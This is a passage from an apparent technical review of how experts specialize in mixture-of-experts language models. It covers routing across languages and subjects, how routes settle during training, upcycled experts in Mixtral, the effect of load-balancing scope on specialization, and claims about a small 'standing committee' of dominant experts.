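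| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 groups | Score with 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| All of one broad group | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One small group from each broad group | 0 | 0.99 |
| A single small group | 0.76 | 1.00 |

An expert for a whole subject would score the same at both settings, as in the first row. An expert for an operation that occurs in every subject, such as completing plurals, would have scores like those in the second row. In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens are far higher with 5,000 groups than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the deep experts perform precise operations rather than represent broad subjects.

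The gap alone is weak evidence because finer groups tend to raise any expert's score. The relatively low scores with ten groups are stronger evidence, since an expert that promoted only words from one subject should score high there.

But an expert could work only on legal documents and still score low. Most tokens in a legal document are common words and punctuation, so the expert's mix over ten broad groups might be close to the layer's average. Herbst and colleagues describe such an expert, number 3 in OLMoE's layer 4 (the fifth of 16), which works mostly in legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor". Their labels for individual experts suggest a loose order across the layers, from word pieces through syntax and subject knowledge to formatting, although the patent expert appears early.

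### Languages share experts in the middle layers

Specialization by language changes most clearly with depth. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* compares English with 12 other languages in four models, using FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the router weights over all tokens in each layer and measured how much this average differed from the English version's.

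In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the difference is large in the first layers, smaller in the middle and large again in the last layers for every language. Translations express the same content in different words, so this pattern is consistent with specialization shifting from the input words to something closer to meaning, and then to the predicted words. Earlier research on dense models also found representations shared between languages in the middle layers.

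The other three models show the pattern less cleanly:

- gpt-oss-20b has a clear U-shape, but the difference is larger in the first layers than in the last.
- Phi-3.5-MoE uses the same few experts for all languages in its first layer, so the U-shape appears only without the first two layers. The researchers have no explanation, but suspect poor load balancing.
- OLMoE learned almost entirely from English text. Only French and Chinese, which it can partly process, show a clear U-shape.

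Languages that a model handles very poorly are still routed differently from the others in the middle layers. Bambara, a West African language on which the models score close to chance, is routed very differently from English in every layer. In general, the more a language's middle-layer routing resembles that of English, the better the model answers questions about passages in that language. The correlation between routing difference and accuracy is between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60. These correlations are based on only 12 languages, and related languages also share experts, so they are not enough to show that shared routing causes better understanding.

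In the last layers, two random tokens from a non-English sentence share far more experts than two from an English sentence. The researchers suggest that only a few experts specialize in producing other languages, while many are available for English.

#### How the formula affects the curve

Routers tend to become more decisive with depth, concentrating their weights on fewer experts. Two concentrated distributions can differ more than two nearly even ones, so a plain Jensen–Shannon divergence can rise with depth for this reason alone. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* therefore divides it by an upper limit that depends on how concentrated the weights are:

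normalized divergence = JSD(p, q) / (log N − ½[H(p) + H(q)])

Here p and q are the average router weights for the two languages, H is their entropy and N is the number of experts. Suppose each layer has 128 experts, so log₂ N is 7. If the average entropy is 6 bits in an early layer and the divergence is 0.2, the normalized value is 0.2/(7 − 6) = 0.2. If the average entropy is 5 bits in a late layer and the divergence is 0.3, the normalized value is 0.3/(7 − 5) = 0.15. The divergence rises from the early layer to the late one, but the normalized value falls.

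The correction can be too strong. The divergence can never exceed 1 bit, so the late layer in this example could score at most 0.5. This lowers late values relative to early ones. The high values in the first layers therefore depend more on the correction than the values in the last layers do.

A second study, *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, removes most of this worry for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It applies the plain divergence to how often the router selects each expert, and also finds that languages are most alike in the middle layers. The divergence changes less across layers for related languages than for distant ones.

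The U-shape is compatible with the strong sorting that Herbst and colleagues found in OLMoE's middle layers, because a layer can sort tokens sharply by a property that translations share. Its experts are then specialized, but not by language.

#### Switching off language experts

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also identifies experts exclusive to one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, the researchers took the 15 experts that the router selected most often for each of ten languages. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's routing shares, summed over all ten languages. For an expert with no preference, each language would account for 10%. The number of exclusive experts per layer also follows a U-shape, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle.

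They then blocked each language's exclusive experts in five layers at a time and gave the model math problems in eight languages. The table shows averages for the language whose experts they blocked. Language consistency measures whether the model answers in the intended language.

| Layers with blocked experts | Accuracy | Language consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| First five (0–4) | 73.1% | 92.0% |
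| Middle five (22–26) | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Last five (43–47) | 78.4% | 56.9% |

With a language's early experts blocked, the model often misinterpreted the question. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali, but by less than six points in every other language. With the late experts blocked, the model often solved the problem but mixed languages in the answer. In French, language consistency fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.0%. Blocking the experts of other languages had little effect, so the damage depends on which experts are blocked.

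The middle layers have few exclusive experts, so blocking those experts removes little from the model, and the result is less informative than it looks. Accuracy in Swahili still fell by 6.8 points. A fairer comparison would block the same number of experts at every depth.

#### Boosting shared experts

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* tests the middle layers in the opposite way, by strengthening some of their experts. The researchers identified experts that the router selects more often for English mathematics problems than for general English text. They then raised those experts' router scores while the models solved problems in ten other languages.

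| Model | Layers changed | Accuracy in other languages | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 76.4% → 78.0% | 95.2% → 94.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 57.5% → 58.9% | 88.0% → 85.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 68.9% → 71.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% |

Since English did not improve, the boost seems to help other languages use experts that English already uses. But the gains are small, and the researchers tuned the number of experts and the strength of the boost for each model. The choice of layers mattered more than either setting, and extending the boost slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports the same pattern with a different method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Steering the middle layers towards experts associated with English raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, but steering early or late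 layers lowered it.

#### Subjects show the opposite pattern

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* compared the routing of English mathematics problems and medical instructions with that of general English sentences and found the largest differences in the middle layers. The pattern was weaker than the one for languages, which makes sense because texts on different subjects in one language still share most of their common words. The peak in the middle layers agrees with Olson and colleagues' finding that a word's sense affects its route most there.

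Unlike the translations, these texts differ in format as well as subject, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. An average over experts can also hide exceptions, such as the first-layer OLMoE expert that receives nearly every token from arXiv papers.

### Unrelated prompts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b

Wang and colleagues compared which experts gpt-oss-20b used for a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and for a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. While the model was reading the prompts, both used almost the same experts in the deeper layers, about equally often. If late layers sort by the next word, such unrelated texts should use different experts there. The difference appeared as the model wrote its answer to the exam question, and it appeared sooner in later layers.

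Wang and colleagues then tested whether the rarely used experts mattered by deleting them. In each of the last two layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the router selected most often for one handwritten paragraph. This raised the model's prediction error on prompts by less than 10% across four topics. When the text also included answers, the error rose substantially, whether or not the model had written the answers itself. The deleted experts therefore matter for answers, even though the model rarely uses them on prompts.

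The suggested cause is the fixed format of gpt-oss's replies. Each reply begins with the same markers, and in both of the paper's examples the reasoning that follows starts with "We need to". The last layers may be preparing this opening regardless of the prompt's topic.

This explains the end of a prompt better than the hundreds or thousands of tokens before it, which must also use similar experts for the totals to match. Perhaps the later stages of training rewarded only the model's replies, and so did little to train the last layers to predict the words of a prompt. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

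Their other checks partly support the role of the reply format. When they removed the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a user's message, gpt-oss-20b's expert use on unrelated texts still became more similar with depth, but the convergence was weaker. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which follows instructions but is not a reasoning model, showed no comparable convergence, though it differs from gpt-oss-20b in many other ways.

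One reason may be that hidden states can grow more alike. On ordinary web text, the hidden states of different tokens became more similar with depth in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base. This similarity alone did not make unrelated texts use the same experts. Wang and colleagues made unrelated texts use similar experts in other models by repeating each text up to 12 times, which strengthened the component that the hidden states share. Expert use then became almost as similar between unrelated texts as between texts from the same domain. In the examples they give, the model still continued the texts differently, so similar expert use can still lead to different output.

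The convergence may also explain why routing in gpt-oss-20b differs less between languages in the last layers than in the first. That comparison used sentences given to the model as input, not text it generated. If the last layers route unrelated prompts similarly, they may do the same for prompts in different languages, even if generating text in those languages requires different experts. Measuring routing while the model generates text in each language would test this.

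## When in training does specialization form, and what strengthens or weakens it?

The results so far come almost entirely from finished models. OLMoE and OpenMoE also released checkpoints saved during training, which let researchers track how the same tokens are routed over time. A token's route settles early, but the experts keep changing for much longer. How sharply the experts divide the work seems to depend on how they are initialized and how strictly training enforces an even load.

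### Most routes settle early

Muennighoff and colleagues compare OLMoE's checkpoints with the final model using a measure they call router saturation. For every token in a sample of web text, they count how many of the experts selected at checkpoint t are also among those the final model selects, and then average over the tokens:

saturation(t) = average of |experts at t ∩ experts at the end| / k

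At 100%, every token already has its final set of experts. Random routing would give 12.5%, or one expert in common out of eight.

After 20 billion tokens of training, saturation had reached about 60% in the layers that settled fastest, so a token already went to about five of its eight final experts. The paper calls this 1% of training, although 20 billion out of 5,133 billion tokens is closer to 0.4%. After 40% of training, saturation had reached about 80%, or between six and seven experts. The highest-scoring expert settled more slowly than the set of eight, which is possible because two experts can swap ranks without either leaving the set.

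Routing settled in later layers before earlier ones, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. Dai and colleagues had noticed that load balancing takes longest in the first layer, so they used a dense block there in DeepSeekMoE. Muennighoff and colleagues think the two observations are linked, because an expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than the others while routes are still changing.

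Saturation shows when the assignment of tokens to experts stops changing, but this can happen before the experts specialize. A hash layer, which assigns tokens by a fixed random rule, has 100% saturation from the first step, before its experts have learned anything.

OpenMoE is a harder test because its developers changed the training halfway through. After 780 billion tokens, they cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 15% (the paper also gives 20%). They also switched from UL2, a mixture of tasks that includes filling in missing passages, to ordinary next-token prediction. The stable routes that Xue and colleagues found for "ed" and "an" persisted through both changes, but this is evidence about only two tokens. Xue and colleagues suggest that the model learns its routes around the warm-up phase at the start of training, but their checkpoints are 200 billion tokens apart, which is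 too far apart to confirm this.

They explain the stability by saying that routing reinforces itself. An expert that usually receives a token gets better at processing it, so sending the token elsewhere increases the prediction error, and training pushes the token back. Muennighoff and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a model without load balancing. In the first layer, every token initially went to the same expert. A second expert eventually received some of the tokens, and the other experts stayed almost unused.

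Load balancing may be unnecessary after pretraining. When Muennighoff and colleagues turned off the load-balancing penalty while fine-tuning OLMoE to follow instructions, tokens remained spread over the experts in about the same way.

### The neurons inside the experts keep changing

An expert can keep receiving the same tokens during training but process them differently. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* tests this by ranking the neurons in each layer by importance at successive checkpoints. It ranks the experts in the same way, using the total importance of each expert's neurons. A rank correlation of 1 between two checkpoints means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

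The study covers both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions. OLMoE has checkpoints for both phases. For a second comparison, the researchers combined OpenMoE's pre-training with the post-training of another open model, Instella.

| Checkpoints compared | Neurons | Whole experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighbouring checkpoints in pre-training | 0.939 | 0.990 |
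| OpenMoE, neighbouring checkpoints in pre-training | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Instella, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.853 | 0.915 |

The values are medians over layers and domains. The small changes between checkpoints add up, so the correlation for neurons between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE. Over all of post-training, the median correlation for neurons was 0.997 to 0.998. Most of the change in post-training came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The later steps, which train on preferences between answers or on reasoning, barely changed the rankings.

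The comparison makes the contrasts look larger than they are. An expert's importance is the total across its neurons, which hides changes that cancel out. If half the neurons gain importance and the other half lose the same amount, the total stays the same even though the neurons' ranking has changed. Whole experts would therefore look more stable than neurons in almost any network. The contrast between pre-training and post-training also depends on the amount of training between checkpoints, which the study did not equalize. Instella's fine-tuning step changed the neurons about as much as a typical step between OpenMoE's pre-training checkpoints.

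The researchers also checked whether the neurons changed only because the routing did. They selected pairs of checkpoints where at most 5% of the load had moved from one expert to another but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On new text, 209 of 240 such cases in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. Neurons can therefore reorganize while the load hardly changes. But load is a coarse measure of routing. If an expert loses all its commas and gains an equal number of full stops, its load stays the same even though its neurons now process different tokens. OLMoE's saturation figures show that tokens were still changing experts during this time.

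Rough specialization by domain nevertheless appears early. After 20 billion tokens, two samples from the same domain already shared far more of their most important neurons than samples from different domains did, and this remained true throughout training. However, pre-training keeps changing which neurons specialize in each domain.

### Experts that start as copies

If specialization forms early in training, the experts' initial state could matter a great deal. People usually explain Mixtral's weak specialization this way, saying that its developers upcycled it from Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company.

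Upcycled experts begin with nothing to distinguish them. Suppose the router selects experts 1 and 2, with weights g₁ and g₂ that add up to one, as they do in Mixtral. If both experts are copies of the same block E, the layer's output is

y = g₁E(x) + g₂E(x) = E(x)

When all experts start out identical, the output is the same whichever ones the router picks, so its choice doesn't affect the prediction error. The experts can diverge only because the router happens to send them different tokens and give them different weights. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that starting from the same solution limits how far the experts can specialize.

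#### Evidence from Mixtral's weights

Mistral AI has not published how it trained Mixtral, but the weights contain strong evidence of copying. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned each expert's weight matrices into vectors and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same for DeepSeekMoE and xAI's Grok-1, both trained from scratch.

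| Comparison | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|
| Mixtral's experts with one another | mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Mixtral's experts with Mistral 7B's feed-forward block | about 0.6 |
| DeepSeekMoE's experts with one another | close to 0 |
| Grok-1's experts with one another | close to 0 |

The two figures for Mixtral are consistent. If every expert has a similarity of 0.6 with a common ancestor and has otherwise changed in its own unrelated direction, any two experts should have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is within the range that Lo and colleagues found.

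The order of the neurons in Mixtral's experts is even harder to explain without copying. Neuron order is arbitrary, like the numbering of experts, so similar neurons would be in the same position only by chance if two experts were trained from separate random starting points. Lo and colleagues searched for the order that would make two experts as similar as possible. In Mixtral, it largely matched the neurons' existing order, with a rank correlation of 0.75. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, the correlation was practically zero.

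Lo and colleagues still call upcycling a conjecture. The similarities suggest a common origin, possibly Mistral 7B or an earlier version of it.

#### Does copying explain the weak specialization?

Even if Mixtral's experts started as copies, their weak specialization could have another cause. Mixtral differs from OLMoE in the number and size of its experts, in its data, and probably in many details of its training.

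Grok-1 shows that training from scratch does not guarantee that experts will behave differently from one another. Like Mixtral, it has eight large experts per layer and activates two. Its experts have almost unrelated weights, but Lo and colleagues found that they produced very similar outputs for every token in a short test sentence. The researchers suspect that each expert is large enough to learn a bit of everything. The size of Mixtral's experts could have the same effect.

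Muennighoff and colleagues tested upcycling in a controlled experiment. They copied the feed-forward blocks of a dense model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts per layer and trained the result on 610 billion more tokens. They also trained an otherwise identical model from scratch on 610 billion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and moved ahead at about 600 billion. Adding random noise to the copies, which should help them diverge, did not improve the upcycled model.

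These results fit the idea that a shared starting point limits how much experts specialize, but the researchers compared prediction error and test scores, not routing. Measuring the domain preferences of two such models would test the explanation directly.

### How much text must be balanced at once

Load balancing offers another explanation, and researchers have tested it by training models. Muennighoff and colleagues use the standard penalty, which training adds to the prediction error:

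L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives that expert. The penalty is 1 when the load is even and rises when a few experts receive most of the tokens.

The effect of this penalty depends on which tokens it covers. For example, suppose a layer has four experts, with one active per token. Half of the training data is code, which the router sends with full confidence to experts A and B in equal parts, and half is prose, which it sends to C and D in the same way. Over a mixed batch, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, the ideal value. In a batch that contains only code, A and B get half of the tokens each, and the penalty is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2, even though the load over the whole dataset is even. To bring the penalty on that batch back to 1, the router would have to spread the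 code over all four experts.

*Demons in the Detail*, mainly by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that this happens in most large training runs. Developers divide each step's data among many chips, and common software calculates the penalty separately for each chip's few sequences (a micro-batch), which often come from a single domain. *Demons in the Detail* proposes that the chips first share their counts of the tokens each expert received, so that the penalty covers the whole batch. This requires sending only one number per expert.

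The researchers trained several models with narrow and wide balancing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Model and training data | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% | 13.6% → 15.3% |
| 3.4 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
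| 15 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% | 48.1% → 54.3% |
| 43 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% | 42.1% → 46.3% |

Wide balancing also made routing differ more between domains. With narrow balancing, the router chose experts nearly equally often on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With wide balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts for code.

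These are routing frequencies, so the experts could be responding to the words typical of each domain. The researchers acknowledge that they did not validate the specialization more rigorously. But they kept the architecture and data fixed in the comparison, so the difference in routing must come from the balancing.

#### Variety or sheer number of tokens?

A wide batch contains more varied tokens, and it also contains more of them, which makes the load estimate steadier. To separate these effects, the researchers calculated the load from a random sample of the whole batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. In the smallest experiment, this gave a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167). The variety of the text therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

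Weakening the narrow penalty did not have the same effect. Reducing its weight to an eighth lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

Wide balancing slows training because some chips receive more work than others at a given moment. Each training step of the largest model took 5.8% longer. Adding back a very weak penalty on the micro-batches reduced the slowdown to 2.6% but slightly worsened perplexity.

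#### Changing the rule during training

The researchers also switched between narrow and wide balancing partway through training, which tests how firmly early routes are fixed.

| Sequences balanced together | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 after 50% of training | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after 30% | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 after 10% | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
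| 512, then 2 after 50% | 7.373 |

A model that switched to wide balancing after only a tenth of its training gained just over half of the possible improvement. *Demons in the Detail* attributes the shortfall to routers that had already settled, which agrees with OLMoE's saturation results.

The last row complicates this account, because a model with wide balancing for half of its training lost nearly all of its advantage after switching to narrow balancing. If its routes had been fixed by then, the new penalty could not have hurt performance so much. Early routes seem to persist when nothing pushes against them, as in OpenMoE, but a strong enough penalty can still break them up. The experiment measured perplexity rather than routing, so this evidence is indirect.

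#### DeepSeek-V3 and balancing without a penalty

DeepSeek's developers reached a similar result with another method. Instead of adding a penalty, they give each expert an adjustable bias bᵢ. The router picks the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's score. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, writes the update after each step as

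bᵢ ← bᵢ + η · sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received, n̄ is the average over all experts, and η is a small constant. The bias of an overloaded expert falls a little and that of an underused one rises. It affects which experts the router selects, but not the weights of their outputs.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares how models trained with and without a load-balancing penalty use their experts on text from different domains. The experts specialized more in the model trained without the penalty. The paper also reports the prediction error on new text for small models trained with three kinds of balancing.

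| Balancing method | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Bias, no penalty | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Penalty on the whole batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

A penalty on the whole batch did exactly as well as no penalty, so the harm comes from balancing each sequence separately, and the penalty itself seems harmless. *Demons in the Detail* supports this with results from balancing through biases. Updating the biases from only four sequences at a time gave a perplexity of 8.521, worse than with the narrow penalty, while updating them from 512 sequences gave 8.080.

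The differences in DeepSeek's table are small. An error of 2.253 instead of 2.258 means perplexity is about 0.5% lower, compared with 1.6% in the smallest experiment in *Demons in the Detail*. An earlier paper on the bias method, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), reported a still smaller gain in one of its settings, where perplexity fell from 9.604 to 9.599 while the load became much more balanced.

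DeepSeek-V3 itself was still trained with a very weak penalty on each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance, as the survey points out.

### Why balancing hides what a batch has in common

Wang and colleagues, who explain routing by the geometry of hidden states, offer a mathematical reason why narrow balancing could suppress specialization. Their Proposition 2 treats the hidden state of each token in a batch as the sum of two parts:

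xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

The vector μ is the same for all tokens in the batch, and the vectors ξᵢ, which distinguish the tokens, average out to zero. The proposition concerns a simplified balancing penalty, the squared distance between the average router weights and an even distribution. It states that a router W that nearly minimizes this penalty must satisfy

Wμ ≈ (c, c, …, c)

for some number c. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it has no influence on which experts the router picks.

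The proof has three steps.

1. For small scores z, the softmax is approximately linear: each expert's weight is about 1/N plus 1/N times the difference between its score and the average score.
2. Averaging over the batch removes the ξᵢ, since they add up to zero. The average weights then depend only on Wμ.
3. The penalty is therefore about (1/N²) times the squared length of Wμ after subtracting its average. It is close to zero only if all entries of Wμ are nearly equal.

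With two experts, for example, suppose that μ adds 0.4 to expert A's score and nothing to expert B's. A token with no distinguishing part would get weights of about 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and routing across the whole batch would be biased towards A. The penalty pushes the router towards having μ add 0.2 to both scores, so that the choice of expert depends on how the tokens differ.

In a batch of varied text, μ contains only what all kinds of text share, so the router loses little by ignoring it. The difference between code and prose is in the ξᵢ, where the router can still use it. In a batch of pure code, μ also contains what marks the text as code, so the penalty pushes the router to ignore that too. If the next batch is all medical text, the same happens with what marks text as medical. Over many batches, the router has to ignore every direction that separates one subject from another.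 Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the results in *Demons in the Detail*, but they did not train models to test it.

The proposition describes a router trained only to balance load across experts. Real training also rewards accurate prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect the shared directions to weaken but not disappear. The approximation in the first step also fails when the router's scores are far apart.

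#### Evidence from trained routers

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty. Its hidden states grow more alike with depth, but from about the middle of the network the router's scores do not grow more alike to the same degree. As the proposition predicts, the router matrix also responds less to the direction the hidden states share most than to the next two directions.

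They found no such pattern in Trinity-Mini-Base and Moonlight-16B, whose developers balanced the load without a penalty. A bias could explain this, because it can offset an expert's excess popularity directly, leaving the router matrix with nothing to correct. But both models differ from gpt-oss-20b in their optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the optimizer. Trinity-Mini-Base, whose hidden states do not converge with depth, also has less of a shared direction to suppress.

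### Do models improve when their experts specialize more?

In several of these experiments, quality and specialization rose together, but one did not necessarily cause the other. Wide balancing relaxes a constraint on the router, so it can select whichever experts predict best, and the clearer specialization by domain might be only a side effect.

The same problem affects a design that changes the selection step. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, replaced the softmax and top-k steps with a rule that activates every expert whose score is above zero:

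gᵢ = max(0, sᵢ)

The number of active experts can then vary from token to token, and an adjustable penalty keeps the average at the intended level. Rare tokens tend to activate more experts than common ones such as "the". The rule also makes the router easier to train, because it avoids the abrupt change that occurs in top-k routing when two experts swap places at the cut-off.

In a small ReMoE model with eight experts per layer, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, a far larger share than it received from other sources. Most experts in a comparable top-k model received about the same share of every source. All three sites contain a lot of code or mathematical notation, so the ReMoE expert could be specializing in symbols more than in subjects.

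ReMoE had a lower prediction error than top-k routing at every model size and number of experts tested. It averaged 40.03% over seven tests, compared with 39.67% for top-k routing, but was nearly four points worse on one. These models were trained on only 30 billion tokens. The smoother training, the varying number of active experts or the specialization could each have produced the improvement.

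Some developers make specialization an explicit goal of training. Wang and colleagues cite *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) as an example. They argue that without such a goal, there is no reason to expect routing to match human categories.

Specialization by subject seems to do little for quality in itself, since EMO, the model with a pool of experts for each document, had test scores no better overall than those of the ordinary model. If clearer specialization, rather than the removal of a constraint, were the main source of the gains from wide balancing, EMO should have shown some of them too, unless the constraint added by its own rule cancelled them out.

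## Do a few experts do most of the work?

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small group of experts takes most of the routing weight in every domain, even though load balancing pushes a router to use all its experts about equally. In the paper's account, this "standing committee" handles sentence structure and the framing of a question, while the other experts supply subject knowledge.

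They found such groups in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts per layer, plus 64 routed experts, six of which are active per token. A committee is more surprising in this model because the shared experts are meant to handle the common work.

### How the committee is identified

Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law. They then took three steps in each layer.

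1. They recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question and averaged them within each domain.
2. They ranked the experts in each domain by average weight, and kept those that ranked in the top k in at least eight of the nine domains.
3. For each remaining expert, they calculated its average rank and how much its rank varied between domains. The committee consists of the experts that no other expert beats on both counts.

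The table summarizes their results for all layers.

| Model | Layers | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Median share | Layers where the share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 28% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 42% | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 40% | 5 |

The committee captures most of the routing weight in only 15 of the 90 layers, although the paper's abstract says it does so consistently.

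Even the committees' high shares of the weight are largely due to their size. If DeepSeek-V2-Lite always selected the same six experts and weighted them equally, any four of them would receive 67% of the weight. Its three committees of four receive 65.5%, 66.3% and 70.5%. Committee members therefore get only slightly more weight than the other experts selected with them.

Committee size is also a poor measure of how centralized a layer is. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranks first in all nine domains. No other expert matches it, so the committee has one member and a share of only 21.5%. A layer whose top expert changes between domains can have a larger committee and therefore a larger share.

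The router often selects the same experts for different domains. Pairs of domains in OLMoE have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87 between their top eight experts, which means that they share between seven and eight of them on average. The Gini coefficient also indicates that routing is concentrated. It is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert receives everything. If a router always chose the same k of N experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N.

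| Model | Measured Gini coefficient | Same k experts every time, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.947 | 0.938 |

So at the end of an MMLU question, the router picks nearly the same k experts for every subject and weights them fairly evenly.

### Does the committee exist outside exam questions?

The last token of an exam question is an unusual place to look for subject knowledge. MMLU prompts commonly end with a fixed cue such as "Answer:", after which the model must produce one of four letters. With such a prompt, the model reads the same last token and predicts the same kind of token in every domain. Both influence routing, so the same experts should be active for chemistry and law, even if the model uses different experts for the words of the questions.

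Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who explain routing by the geometry of hidden states, make a related objection. They suggest that committees reflect information common to the hidden states, perhaps because the questions share their syntax or because the model performs some of the same computation on any text. They also point out that MMLU questions are short, under 100 tokens. They did not repeat the committee analysis on longer texts.

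Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web text samples in ten languages, which they grouped into four "domains". They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight in the 14 layers they report. This suggests that committees don't depend on the exam format. However, the average sample was shorter than the 512-token limit, so many samples probably ended where the document did, often with a full stop. The last token may therefore still have been similar across languages.

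The members also changed with the text, so the committee is hardly "domain-invariant". Only eight of the 28 committee members on web text were also on the MMLU committee in the same layer. About one would match by chance, so some experts are prominent in both kinds of text, but most are not.

OLMoE provides stronger evidence against a permanent committee. Its developers measured co-activation on web text, counting every token instead of only the last. In the layer they call layer 7 (the eighth), the MMLU committee is experts 13 and 45. If the router selected expert 13 for nearly every token, every other expert in the layer would have nearly 100% co-activation with it. But few experts in a layer are often active together, which the developers took as a sign that there is little redundancy among them.

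Herbst and colleagues note that experts can process vastly different numbers of tokens, so low co-activation doesn't mean that all experts are used equally. It also doesn't show whether experts in different layers form groups. *Specialization through Collaboration* (2026) reports that they do, and that these groups have functions such as mathematical reasoning or syntactic processing. Unlike a committee, such a group is active for a particular kind of work.

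### What do committee members do?

The claim that committees handle structure comes from a case study of individual words. In OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread across many experts. But a word counted only if it activated the same expert in at least three domains. Chemical symbols rarely appear in questions on law or history, so they were unlikely to meet this condition, whichever experts they activated.

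Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and had the model answer MMLU questions.

| Layer with the committee switched off | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These experts clearly matter for answering the questions. With the committee in layer 26 switched off, only 5% of the answers given were correct (3 of 62). A model that had merely lost its knowledge would still guess correctly a quarter of the time, so this one had probably stopped producing usable answers. That would fit experts that handle the answer format at least as well as it would fit experts that control reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they did not switch off random or equally busy experts for comparison, so the damage may not be specific to committees.

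### Can one expert replace six?

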